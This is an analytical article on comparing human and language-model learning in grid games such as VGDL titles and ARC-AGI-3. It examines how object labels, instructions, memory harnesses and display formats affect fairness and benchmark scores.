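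*Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara, 2024) compared several generations of models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with more than 10,000 Japanese participants on 17 colours and 80 words. It found that the models had improved but still differed systematically from people in the words they assigned to colours. The same colour table might therefore help a person and mislead a model, or the other way round. Neither study involved a game, and both used models that are now old, though newer models presumably still have these associations.

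Two further problems come from how researchers choose the colours. A VGDL designer can give each object type a colour in the game file, and a harness may reuse those colours as labels. If the designer made the goals green and the enemies red, the labels reveal some of the information that was in the names. A player who sees compound names such as DARKBLUE and LIGHTBLUE may also suspect that the two objects are versions of the same thing, which BLUE and BROWN would not suggest.

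### Nonsense words, random strings and single letters

*Lomekwi* compared three pools of non-word labels in its game of locked doors. Claude Opus played 40 episodes with each pool, and the worlds behind the labels were identical across pools.

| Label pool | Examples | Episodes solved | Problems in the transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronounceable nonsense words | mifkand, skond, varmkey | 24 of 40 | Invented rules, objects and messages |
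| Random letters and digits | 5GOSZE6r | 0 of 40 | Lost track of items, acted on objects that did not exist |
| Single letters | k, x, c | 26 of 40 | None reported |

When the labels were nonsense words, the model made up a fantasy game. In one episode it invented a hint, headed "THREE AS ONE", about fusing three things into a "masterglyph". It then added a "rune-sphere" that resets the vault and a "wardbane" that destroys the sphere, and wrote its own victory messages. This matters for a test of in-context learning because a model's replies normally stay in the record it learns from, so it may later treat a false hint it wrote as something that happened.

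The words "sealed vault" in the opening message may have encouraged the fantasy, but they cannot have caused it alone, because the model invented nothing when it read the same message with single letters as labels. The made-up labels themselves sound like names from a fantasy novel. The researchers tried to keep real words out of them by using a dictionary to reject any label that began or ended with a real four-letter word. This filter did not catch "key", which has three letters, and one of their printed examples is "varmkey". In a game about keys, that label contains a word the labels were meant to replace, whichever object it names.

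Random strings stopped the inventions, but the model couldn't use them reliably. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, and a common word is often a single token. A string such as 5GOSZE6r breaks into several tokens in an unfamiliar sequence, which the model has to reproduce in full whenever it mentions the object. Claude Opus misremembered what it was holding and named objects that weren't there. The harness also ends an episode after four consecutive turns without a readable move, and such turns were more common with these labels. The score of zero therefore reflects trouble copying the labels and keeping track of objects, and is almost no evidence of whether the model could have discovered the machine.

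The difficulty may be smaller in other tasks. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* also used random strings as one of its disguises, but its models were given the full rules and only had to work out what followed from them, whereas a *Lomekwi* player has to keep track of a growing collection of objects over dozens of turns.

*Lomekwi* settled on single letters for all its reported results. The transcripts justify choosing them over nonsense words better than the scores do, since a gap of two episodes in forty could easily be luck. With nonsense words, the model got many of its wins by brute force, examining doors until it had found all the keys, while its reasoning was full of things that did not exist.

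The comparison covers one model and one game, so it can't establish that letters are best in general. The English alphabet also has only 26 letters, and some have associations. For example, "k" might suggest a key, and maps in VGDL files commonly use "w" for a wall. The letter "a" is also an English word. *Lomekwi*'s harness ignores articles in the model's replies so that "combine a foo with a bar" works, and a harness like that must not discard "a" when it is a label. Letters do suit comparisons with people, because a person can see a tile marked "k" while the model reads "k". Those two displays are more alike than a gold square and the word GOLD.

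### What random assignment achieves

Every label pool carries some meaning, so researchers also assign the labels at random. Suppose the key, the door and the deadly creature that stands still in the previous section's level are randomly labelled ORANGE, GREEN and GOLD, and a player always goes to GOLD first because it sounds valuable. Two of the six possible assignments make GOLD the creature, so over many random assignments this player dies on the first touch one time in three, as often as a player who picks an object at random. With n types and n labels, each label has a 1/n chance of landing on each type, so choosing the first object by any label preference does no better or worse than chance on average. *Lomekwi* calls any remaining association "uninformative on average".

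A single run uses only one assignment of labels to objects. A player that likes gold will die on the first touch if GOLD is the creature, but will start well if GOLD is the key. Two models that are equally able to learn could get very different results from one run each because they read different things into the same word.

Repetition reduces this luck slowly. *Lomekwi* ran 20 episodes for each model and game setting, and Tsividis and colleagues had 20 people play each game. Over 20 random assignments of three labels, the creature would be labeled GOLD 6.7 times on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so four or nine times would not be unusual.

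*Lomekwi* improves on independent draws by generating both the labels and the world from the episode's number, so different models face the same assignments in the same setting. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't help when a label misleads one model and not another. Researchers can also use every label for every object equally often. With three objects, six runs cover all the assignments. With eight objects there are 40,320 assignments, but eight runs are enough to balance the labels if they shift by one object each run, so that each object gets each label once.

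Even perfect balance doesn't make a suggestive label harmless. In the previous section, a player gave a 90% probability to one arrangement of the three objects and 2% to each of the other five. With names, that belief came from conventions that usually hold. If a player draws an equally strong belief from random labels, the favoured arrangement is right only one time in six. The player then has 0.15 bits left to learn in that one case and 5.6 bits in the other five, which averages about 4.7 bits. A player who reads nothing into the labels has 2.58. In general, if q(a) is the probability that a player gives to arrangement a before the first move, then over the six equally likely arrangements:

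```
average bits to learn  =  (1/6) × Σ −log2 q(a)   ≥   log2 6
```

The two sides are equal only when the player gives every arrangement the same probability, because favoring any arrangement hurts the player more when it is wrong than it helps when it is right.

Weak leanings add very little to what a player has to learn. A player who gives 25% to one of six arrangements and 15% to each of the others has an average of 2.61 bits to learn, compared with 2.58 for a player with no leaning. A pool of dull labels therefore helps by keeping leanings weak, which random assignment cannot do. *Lomekwi* drew new nonsense words in every episode, but Claude Opus still added runes and wards to the vault.

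## Giving people and models the same facts about the game

Well-chosen labels stop a player from inferring the rules from the object names. But people and models also see the game in different forms and receive different instructions, which makes them harder to compare. The comparison is fair only if researchers tell neither side a rule that the other has to discover.

In the level with the key, the door and the deadly creature, people might be told only how to move, while the model's prompt adds that some objects in such games kill the avatar and that others are useless until the player has collected something. The model still has to work out which colour is which, but it already knows what kinds of objects to look for, while people have to discover this as well. If the model then wins in fewer moves than people do, it may have learned faster, or it may have had less to learn. Discovery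 steps, the number of moves a player makes on a level up to and including the first win, can't distinguish between these explanations.

Telling only one side a fact about the game skews the comparison more when the fact takes longer to discover by playing. A player who sees four objects and doesn't know which one it controls can usually find out by pressing an arrow key once, so being told saves it about one move. The rule that ORANGE has to come before GREEN can take dozens of moves to find, so telling only one side could decide the result.

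Giving a person and a language model the same instructions doesn't give them the same prior knowledge, so any remaining difference in performance may come from what each already believed.

### Ninety games and a list of controls

Tsividis and colleagues came close to this standard with 300 people and 90 VGDL games in colour-only display. The researchers told participants that the controls were the arrow keys and the space bar, and advised them to work out each game's rules if they wanted to do well. The remaining instructions explained that each game had several levels, that players had to complete one to reach the next, and that they could restart a level if they got stuck or abandon the game and forfeit any bonus. The researchers did not tell participants which block they controlled or what counted as winning.

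The 90 games were 27 originals and their variants, which differed in the objects present, how objects behaved, or the conditions for winning and losing. A player who had learned one variant would have known much of the next, so nobody played two variants of the same game. Each person played six games in random order. After each game, the researchers asked participants whether they had played it before, and excluded the data if they had. The same question would help little with a language model, which can't reliably report what its training data contained.

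The games ran differently for people and for programs. For people, creatures kept moving whether or not anybody pressed a key. For a program, the game waited for a move, and one possible move was to do nothing. If the researchers had counted ticks of the game's clock, they would have charged people for the time they spent thinking. They counted the player's own actions instead, and combined speed with progress in one measure:

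```
learning efficiency = (levels completed / levels in game)
                      × (levels completed / steps to completion)
```

A player who completes all five levels of a game in 500 steps scores 1 × 5/500, or 0.01. A player who completes four of the five in 1,000 steps scores 0.8 × 4/1,000, or 0.0032.

EMPA, the program that learns by testing explicit hypotheses about the rules, was within a factor of ten of people's efficiency on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, the main deep learning program, is a variant of the network that first learned to play Atari games at a human level. It was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

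EMPA started with facts that people did not have. Besides the identities of the avatar and the walls, it had the rule vocabulary, which lists the object types and interactions that this family of games can contain. The vocabulary included 14 kinds of interaction, such as destroying, collecting and teleporting. EMPA also assumed that a player wins or loses when the number of objects of some type reaches zero. Its input gave the objects' positions and named the events between them, so it did not have to infer a collision's effects from a picture.

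People had knowledge that EMPA lacked. They expect a game to have one way of winning, so after a first win they tend to repeat what worked, whereas EMPA may keep looking for other ways. But EMPA always considered all its available moves, while people sometimes neglected useful ones. Tsividis and colleagues say these differences tend to balance out. They gave EMPA human-like expectations because they wanted to explain how people who already have such expectations learn a new game. The rule vocabulary is therefore part of their theory, but it is a head start if the question is which of two players learns better from the same facts.

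The result depended on EMPA's exploration and planning as well as the vocabulary. EMPA failed about as many games as DDQN when the researchers replaced its planned exploration with largely random moves or removed parts of its planner.

People clearly learned from playing these games. Over all their attempts, they usually touched each type of game-ending object only a handful of times, while DDQN touched such objects hundreds or thousands of times. Most people mastered several levels of plain coloured blocks within several hundred actions.

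### Nine minutes per game in a brain scanner

In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) recorded people's brain activity while they learned games of this kind, and found evidence that the prefrontal cortex represents a player's current theory of the rules. Csaba and colleagues later used these recordings as the human data in *Reason to Play*, where they describe the procedure.

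Thirty-two adults each played six games of nine levels. Each level lasted 60 seconds and restarted immediately if the player won or died. The next level then began, whether or not the player had won. Participants received a bonus based on their highest winning score on a randomly chosen level.

Participants saw coloured squares with abstract symbols on them. The researchers told them that the colours and symbols only identified objects within a game and carried no information about its rules. With this notice, people who would otherwise avoid red squares learn that they have no reason to, without learning any rules. Tsividis and colleagues mention no such notice in their instructions. DeepSeek V3.2 also had none in the run where its output raised the possibility that GOLD was a treasure, though one extra sentence would have provided it.

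The order of play made the task harder. People played the first three levels of all six games, then the next three levels of each, then the last three. Someone returning to *Zelda* had usually played several other games since, each with its own squares and rules, and had to remember what the squares in *Zelda* did.

### How the models played

Csaba and colleagues tested eight reasoning models on these games: five Qwen3.5 models, with between 9 and 397 billion weights, and DeepSeek V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. They tested no models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

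All 32 people played *Zelda* and *Chase*, mentioned above, and three other games. In *Bait*, the avatar pushes boxes into deadly holes to clear a path to a key and a door. In *Helper*, it gets food to other creatures, and in *Lemmings*, it digs tunnels to lead a stream of walking creatures to safety. For their sixth game, 11 people played *Plaque Attack*, a shooting game, and the other 21 played *Avoid George*, in which the avatar keeps a crowd of citizens calm. The models played both sets of six games, so they played the five shared games twice, in separate runs, and each model had 12 × 9 = 108 levels to win.

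The harness kept every observation and move in the record until the end of the run. In the main condition, it also copied the model's written reasoning into the record, so the model could reread its earlier ideas. A model had to win a level twice in a row to reach the next one, and the run ended when the model reached a limit on total steps.

The researchers wrote three versions of the opening instructions. The minimal version lists the available moves and the reply format. The elaborate version adds hints about discovering rules and a general description of how grid games work. The oracle version adds the true rules of the game. All the main results on play come from the elaborate version.

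### Did both sides get the same information?

According to Csaba and colleagues, what the models could read about the objects was "matching exactly the information available to human participants". They have in mind the attributes on display, from colour to the outcome of the last attempt. For those, the claim largely holds. The test as a whole differed in more ways:

| Channel | People | Reasoning models | Likely advantage |
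|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of objects | Coloured squares with abstract symbols, and a notice that neither hints at the rules | Colour words such as GOLD | People, slightly |
| Position | A picture of the grid | Exact coordinates in text | Unclear |
| Score, inventory, last outcome | Available | Available | Neither |
| Advice about rules | No description of game mechanics reported | A description of grid games, with hints about discovering rules | Models |
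| Time | 60 seconds per level, with creatures moving in real time | No clock, only a limit on steps | Models |
| Memory of earlier play | The player's own, with other games in between | A full record, including the model's own reasoning | Models |
| Next level | After 60 seconds, with or without a win | After two wins in a row | Depends on the measure |

The symbols and the coordinates do little harm. Symbols give people a second way, besides colour, to tell types apart. Exact coordinates let a model calculate distances, as DeepSeek did when it worked out that GREEN was 8 squares away and ORANGE 15. A person can't count squares that quickly but can see at a glance whether the way is clear. Both forms affect how easy the game is to play, but neither reveals a rule.

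The elaborate prompt is a more serious problem, because it gives the models, but not the people, hints about the kind of rule to expect. People who have played video games already know much of this, and the models presumably do too, so the hints may have made little difference. DeepSeek V3.2 won its first level of *Zelda* with the minimal prompt, which lacks the hints, but that was one run of a game that people also found easy. The appendix compares the three prompts only by how well the models' internal activity predicts brain activity, so it doesn't show how much the hints helped the models play.

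The time limit matters because discovery steps count only moves, not the thinking between them. DeepSeek produced roughly 2,000 words of reasoning before its first move in the *Zelda* run. Most people would need several minutes to read that much, and the people in the scanner had one minute for the whole level. A model can keep its step count low by working through every possibility before it moves, but a person dodging creatures in real time can't. Csaba and colleagues list reaction speed and time pressure among the demands that these games combine with learning the rules.

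People and models advanced through the levels differently, so the researchers applied the models' rule to the human data afterwards. They left out everything a person did on a level after two consecutive wins, and ended the person's data at the first level they had failed to win twice in a row. But this couldn't change how people had played. Someone who first won with five seconds left had no chance of a second win, and someone hoping for a bonus might have gone after extra points instead of a quick second win.

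### What the other programs received

Csaba and colleagues also compared people with EMPA, DDQN and a second deep learning program, EfficientZero. EfficientZero learns to predict how the game will change and uses those predictions to plan. None of the three programs started with the same facts as the people or the reasoning models.

EMPA had the rule vocabulary and a simulator that could run any game written in it. A reasoning model had to generate possibilities, such as an object teleporting the avatar, without a list of 14 options that included teleporting.

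The deep learning programs had no such list, but they had a lot of practice. DDQN could update its weights up to 100,000 times on each level. For every game, the researchers first tried 256 combinations of settings and kept the best. They ran a similar search for EfficientZero and also gave it three easier warm-up levels per game, which they designed by hand.

They took this care because a badly prepared competitor makes the others look better by comparison. They found seven errors in the DDQN code from the earlier brain study. One limited the program's random exploration to two of its six moves, so it could never try the other four by chance. A program with that fault would look like a slow learner even if it had all the information it needed.

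### Steps to the first win

The researchers pooled discovery steps over games and levels, then measured how far each player's distribution lay from the human one. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest amount of shifting that turns one distribution into another. If both sides have the same number of values, it can be calculated by sorting the two lists, pairing the values in order, and averaging the gaps. The step counts ranged over three orders of magnitude, so the researchers took logarithms first:

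```
distance = average over k of
           | log(player's k-th smallest count) − log(people's k-th smallest count) |
```

Suppose people needed 40, 80 and 160 steps on three levels and a model needed 60, 120 and 240. The model took 1.5 times as many steps as people on every level, so the distance, using natural logarithms, is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A distance of 0.28 corresponds to a typical factor of 1.3, 0.65 to a factor of 1.9, and 3.07 to a factor of more than 20. The measure ignores direction, so a player who is faster than people has the same distance as one who is slower by the same factor.

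These are the main results. The last column gives the steps that a typical win took once the player had already won that level:

| Player | Distance from people in discovery steps | Levels won | Median steps for a repeat win |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 75% (1,303 of 1,728) | 32 |
| Eight reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 11% to 65% (12 to 70 of 108) | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% (104 of 162) | 34 |
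| DDQN | 3.07 | 28% (225 of 792) | 189 |
| EfficientZero | 3.22, with warm-up | not given in the main text | 40 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest to people, at 0.28. *Human-like learning in reasoning models*, a companion paper by the same team (Botos, Kumar and colleagues), also reports that a reasoning model matched human discovery more closely than the other programs did.

The reasoning models won many levels within about a hundred steps, while DDQN's median on *Zelda* was 23,940. The differences in the previous table, including the hints and unlimited thinking time, can't explain such a large gap between reasoning models and deep learning programs. Most of it probably comes from prior knowledge that the networks lacked.

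The comparison among reasoning models, EMPA and people is much less secure, partly because the distance covers only levels that a player won. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, won 12 of its 108 levels, yet its distance from people was smaller than EMPA's. A model that wins a few easy levels at a human pace and fails the rest can have a very small distance. DeepSeek V4-Flash had the largest distance of the eight, at 0.65, although it won more levels than six of the other seven.

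The length of a "step" may also differ between people and models. On the first level of *Avoid George*, the avatar wins by keeping at least one citizen calm for 500 game steps. In the appendix, the median number of discovery steps for this game is about 100 for most of the reasoning models, 86 for people and 400 for EMPA. If all of them had to last the same 500 game steps, a "step" cannot mean the same amount of play for each. Tsividis and colleagues dealt with this by counting only the player's own actions. Without a common unit, a difference of 0.2 between EMPA and a reasoning model could be due more to how steps were counted than to how well each learned.

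### How many levels, out of how many

People won 75% of their levels and DeepSeek V3.2, the best model, won 65%, but the denominators differ. The 32 people each reached all 9 levels of 6 games, 1,728 levels in total, because a time limit moved them on to the next level even if they hadn't won. A model that got stuck never reached the later levels, which were still counted as failures.

A player who can win every level of a game except the second would score eight out of nine under the people's rule and one out of nine under the models' rule. This difference favours people in the main figures. The one-minute limit per level worked against people, since a model could keep trying until it reached its step limit. Neither effect has a simple correction.

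The figures in the appendix are higher and put the best model ahead of people. DeepSeek V3.2 averages 87% over the seven different games, while people average 76%. Qwen3.5-9B goes from 11% to 50%. These figures seem to include only the levels that a model reached. For example, only one group of people played *Plaque Attack*, so a model had nine levels of it to win. The appendix lists DeepSeek V3.2's win rate as 75%, but six out of nine is 67% and seven out of nine is 78%. The denominator must be smaller than nine, and three out of four would fit.

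Leaving out the levels a model never reached means that getting stuck on one level doesn't count against it on later ones. The human figures in the appendix still include all the levels that people reached only because time ran out on the previous one. So comparing 87% with 76% is no better than comparing 65% with 75%. The human figures also conflict for one game, *Plaque Attack*, where the share of levels won is 49% in the main text and 86% in the appendix.

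Progress through the levels is a better guide because here the two-win rule applies to both people and models. Within 1,600 steps, the reasoning models got through four to six of the nine levels on average, and the best of them stayed close to the human curve. This comparison probably favors the models somewhat, because it counts a person's progress only up to the first level they failed to master in a minute, even if they were close to the next win.

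Differences between models also need caution. Each score covers 108 levels but comes from only 12 runs, and a run that stalls early loses all its remaining levels. One unlucky stall on the second level of a game lowers a model's score by eight levels, or about 7 percentage points, which is more than the 6 points between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4-Flash.

The broad pattern of results by game is easier to trust. Most of the models did well on *Bait* and *Zelda*, where the player collects some things and avoids others. They did worse on *Lemmings*, where the player has to predict what other creatures will do, and on *Avoid George*.

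### Winning the same level again

A player who has understood a level should need fewer steps to win it a second time. People took a median of 32 steps for a repeat win, far fewer than for a first win. EMPA took a median of 34. The reasoning models' medians ranged from 45 to 88, even though most of these models had won the first time about as quickly as people did.

Csaba and colleagues read the models' reasoning to find out why. Often a model repeated the exact path of its first win, including the mistakes. If it had gone to the door, then the key, then back to the door, it did the same again, even though it had already written that going straight to the key would be shorter. The larger Qwen models did this less often, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it at all. In its *Zelda* run, DeepSeek V3.2 planned its second attempt with ORANGE first.

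The long repeat wins therefore don't prove that the models had failed to learn the rule, since some of them had stated it correctly but not acted on it. But copying also weakens the two-win rule as a test of learning. On a level where nothing moves by itself, a model can win twice in a row by replaying moves from its record without knowing why they work. This fails on levels with wandering creatures, as it did for the smaller models when the creatures turned up in new places. A win on the next level, with a new layout, is better evidence that a model has learned something general about the objects.

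### Taking away the written reasoning

In a second condition, the models could not write out any reasoning, and the record held only observations and moves. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 65% to 18% of levels won, and the largest Qwen model fell from 55% to 19%. The eight models won between 13% and 31% of levels.

Both conditions used the same labels, rules and observations. The models also had the same weights, including whatever they had learned about keys and enemies. So prior knowledge and a complete record of play were not enough for the stronger models to do well, and they needed to reason about what they had seen. This is some evidence that they won in the main condition by working the games out.

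The fall in scores without reasoning was not quite uniform, though Csaba and colleagues describe it that way. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, won only 11% of levels with reasoning. The lowest score without reasoning was 13%, so Qwen3.5-9B must have done slightly better without it, or at least no worse. The no-reasoning condition also prevents models from both thinking before a move and rereading their earlier thoughts. Testing a model that reasons at every turn but cannot see its earlier reasoning would separate the two effects.

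### Comparisons the study does not make

*Reason to Play* reports no run with the real object names restored, so the models' scores can't show what effect anonymising had. DeepSeek V3.2 won 65% of its levels with colour words as labels. With names like "key" and "enemy", it might have won 90%, or it might still have won 65% if its failures came from poor planning.

Models' scores with the oracle prompt, which states the true rules, would also help. A model that has read the rules has nothing to discover, so any levels it still loses must be ones it can't plan or carry out. The researchers wrote this prompt but report only how it affects the prediction of brain activity. They do recommend that future studies use games that show all the rules from the start. If people played these games too, there would be a baseline for people and one for each model. The number of extra steps each needed without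 the rules would then be a fairer measure of learning than total steps.

The brain results don't fill this gap. The reasoning models' internal activity predicted people's brain activity about ten times as well as the other programs' did, and the figure barely changed when the prompt included the rules. Csaba and colleagues conclude that the match reflects how the models represent the current state of the game, not how they learn or plan.

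They acknowledge that they could not control for expectations from training data, but point out that every program in the comparison had some information about the games. The deep learning programs had trained on the levels themselves, and EMPA had the rule vocabulary. That is a fair point, but a researcher can read EMPA's list of 14 interactions or count DDQN's training steps, and has no way to list what a language model has learned about grid games with a score and an inventory.

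People's beliefs are hidden too, but researchers can ask about them. Csaba and colleagues suggest surveying players straight after each scanning session about which rules they thought they had discovered, on which level, and what had surprised them. Researchers could compare those answers, level by level, with the rules a model writes down in its reasoning.

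## Instructions, memory and format as further sources of advantage

In *Reason to Play*, the models had hints about the rules, had a fuller record of earlier play than people did, and saw a different display. Other studies give a better idea of how much instructions, memory and format can each matter.

### Telling a player what kinds of rule to expect

Colas and colleagues compared their program, which learns from play and written advice, with people and with an ordinary language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B. All of them played VGDL games in colour-only display. Leaving out the people who also read advice from earlier players, each side started with this:

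| | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Arrow keys and space bar | Six moves, and a note that the space bar can shoot or create objects in some games |
| Ways to win | Remove all objects of certain colours, reach an object, or survive | Kill all objects of certain colours, or survive |
| Ways to lose | Run out of time, or let all objects of certain colours disappear | The same |
| Kinds of object | Not in the written instructions | Missiles, random movers, portals, fixed objects and pushable ones |
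| Kinds of collision | Not in the written instructions | One object may kill, push, block or transform the other, or nothing may happen |
| Practice | A short tutorial game | None |
| Memory of play | The player's own | Recent moves, plus up to 400 words of notes |

The tutorial presumably showed people some of the mechanics, but the model's prompt listed much of the rule vocabulary. That list leaves the model fewer possible rules to consider, even when every object is a plain colour.

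Suppose a player with the list considers 10 possible effects for each pair of object types, all equally likely, and a player without it considers 40. The second player has log2 40 − log2 10 = 2 more bits to learn about each pair. Five object types make ten pairs, so the list is worth 20 bits. Even the figure of more than 10^20 rule sets for five objects assumes the vocabulary, because it counts only the games that a designer can write with it. (An appendix to the same paper puts the number at 10^30.)

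A list also shows a player what is worth trying. In *relational*, one of the ten games, the player makes new kinds of object by touching some and pushing others together. The model was told in its prompt that one colour can turn another into a third, and that players can push things. People's written instructions included neither fact, and 40% of the people who played without advice failed to complete even two of the four levels. The researchers' program did well, which they credit to systematic testing. They write that it "received the same information as human participants", but its list of possible effects included transformation, so it started with the information that objects might transform.

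The language model had most of this help and still did badly. It never won more than one level of any game and won no levels in seven of the ten, while the median person completed nine games. Because the hints favoured the model, they can't explain why people did better. The 400-word limit on notes is a bigger problem because it makes it hard to tell whether the model failed to discover the rules or lost track of them. LLaMA-3.1-70B is also far behind current reasoning models.

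### Games without instructions

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by telling both the human players and the models almost nothing. The ARC Prize Foundation did this in ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that it describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The board is a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves. The foundation gave its human testers no instructions about the task. The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest is about how to reply.

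The designers also removed familiar meanings from the display. They used no letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". They keep the games' names secret because a name might hint at the goal, so the public sees only four-character codes such as LS20. Players still need some prior knowledge, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals.

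About ten members of the public tried each candidate game, 486 people in all. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of its testers finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this standard, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can.

For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the testers who completed it. A player's score depends on how its own count compares:

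```
level score = min( 1.15, (baseline actions / player's actions)² )

game score  = Σ (level number × level score) / Σ (level number)
```

An uncompleted level scores zero, and a cap stops fast wins on other levels from making up for it. Suppose a game has five levels, and a model completes the first four, taking twice the baseline number of actions on each. Each of those levels scores 0.25, and the game scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × 0.25 / 15, or about 17%, so the score is a poor guide to how many levels a model won.

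In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. On games with five levels, a model that won the first, deliberately easy level of every game at the human pace and won no others would have scored 6.7%. The models evidently failed even most of the easy levels, or won them very slowly.

A harness can reintroduce instructions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a demonstration harness with "maximum human intelligence" built in, which scored 95.3% on the 25 public games. General advice can help too. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) studied an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on these games, using a prompt that gives no game-specific rules but warns the model that a board may show a timer or a bar of remaining steps. LS20 has such a bar, and the player loses a life when it runs out, but people have to work out what it means for themselves.

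### What a player can look back on

By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which the foundation keeps for testing models. OpenAI suspected that the harness had lowered the score. According to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans or ideas behind them.

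The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One board takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most about 42 boards. In Aioanei and colleagues' data, the people who completed LS20 took 405 to 1,111 actions.

OpenAI's own harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so their separate effects are unknown. It estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

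ARC Prize then tested the next model with both the standard harness and the provider adapter. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The provider adapter preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, gives scores on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
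|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scores in the two columns differ by 36 to 80 points at equal effort, even though the games, their rules and the model's weights were the same. With the standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its reply, which the harness keeps.

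The second column shows that GPT-6 Astra is not poor at learning unfamiliar games, although the 17.5% alone might have suggested that it was. In general, a win under a given harness shows that the model can work out the game with that much memory. A model that fails may never have found the rule, or may have found it and failed to retain it. Showing that a model can't learn a game therefore requires a test in which it could keep what it learned.

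ARC Prize still has a reasonable case for the standard harness. It argues that a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. GPT-6 Astra did this quite well, inventing a compact notation for positions, rules and unfinished plans. But the 62.7% score measures note-taking as well as learning, and a researcher interested only in learning cannot separate the two in that score.

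It is easy to see in transcripts when a model loses a rule. In one run by Aioanei and colleagues, the model wrote that passing over a coloured square recolours the shape. The harness later cut the conversation to save space, and on a subsequent level the model described the goal as "color-agnostic". Aioanei and colleagues examined 109 failed attempts and attributed six mainly to rules lost this way.

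Poor memory probably also makes anonymised labels look more harmful than they are. Suppose the harness drops the part of the record showing that ORANGE opened GREEN. A player with real names can still read "key" and "door" on every turn and guess the rule again, but a player with colours has to rediscover it. Some of the drop in score from removing the names would then come from forgetting.

Scores have continued to rise. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all in November. The list gives one figure per model and doesn't name the harness, although *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used the provider adapter. Comparing figures from different harnesses is risky. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that a widely repeated comparison set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter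 against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without it, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison.

A model can also keep its memory in files. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that records confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses in files, which it can still read after its context has filled up. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC Prize competition. Aioanei and colleagues entered the same competition with the same base model, and their best run scored 34.38. The files can't account for the whole difference, because Frieder also made many other changes, including to the weights in one of the submissions, and credits the combination.

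Memory also affects the human baseline. With the provider adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the human testers had no notepad, and the score doesn't count a model's reasoning as actions. The result is strong evidence that the model can learn these games from very little play, but weaker evidence that it learns more from each move than people do, because a person may repeat a move to check something they only half remember.

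### Pictures, grids of numbers and lists of shapes

People see an ARC-AGI-3 board as a picture. OpenAI's harness sends it to the model as text. An invented board of 7 × 5 cells shows how much the choice of format can matter:

```
GRID OF NUMBERS
0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 5 5 5 0 0 0
0 5 8 5 0 8 0
0 5 5 5 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0

POSITIONS BY COLOUR
5:  (1,1) (2,1) (3,1) (1,2) (3,2) (1,3) (2,3) (3,3)
8:  (2,2) (5,2)

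LIST OF PATCHES
A:  colour 5, ring of 8 cells, encloses B
B:  colour 8, 1 cell, touches A
C:  colour 8, 1 cell, same shape as B
```

All three describe the same board, with 0 as the background. A person looking at the picture would notice the ring and the dot inside it at once. A model reading the grid has to infer that the eight 5s form one object, and on a full board, vertically adjacent cells are 64 numbers apart. Colas and colleagues gave their language model positions grouped by colour, which removes some of this work, while the list of patches removes nearly all of it.

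In Dubey and colleagues' experiments, people were much slower when decoy blocks made it hard to tell what was an object. A bare grid of numbers may put a model in a similar position. *ARC-AGI-3*, however, argues that the format is not what limits models. Its main evidence comes from a variant of one game, TR87, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, with the board in the same format both times.

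This shows that the format doesn't make the game impossible, but it may still make the game harder for a model working unaided. The Duke harness let the model run Python code to search and transform its record of the game, so it didn't have to read the grid of numbers without help. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a harness that has the model write one program to turn the grid into objects and another to predict what each action will do to them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, up from 13.3% with the official one. They reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result, which raises the figure somewhat. The harness also changed how the model tested and planned, so only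 part of the gain comes from its effect on how the model reads the board.

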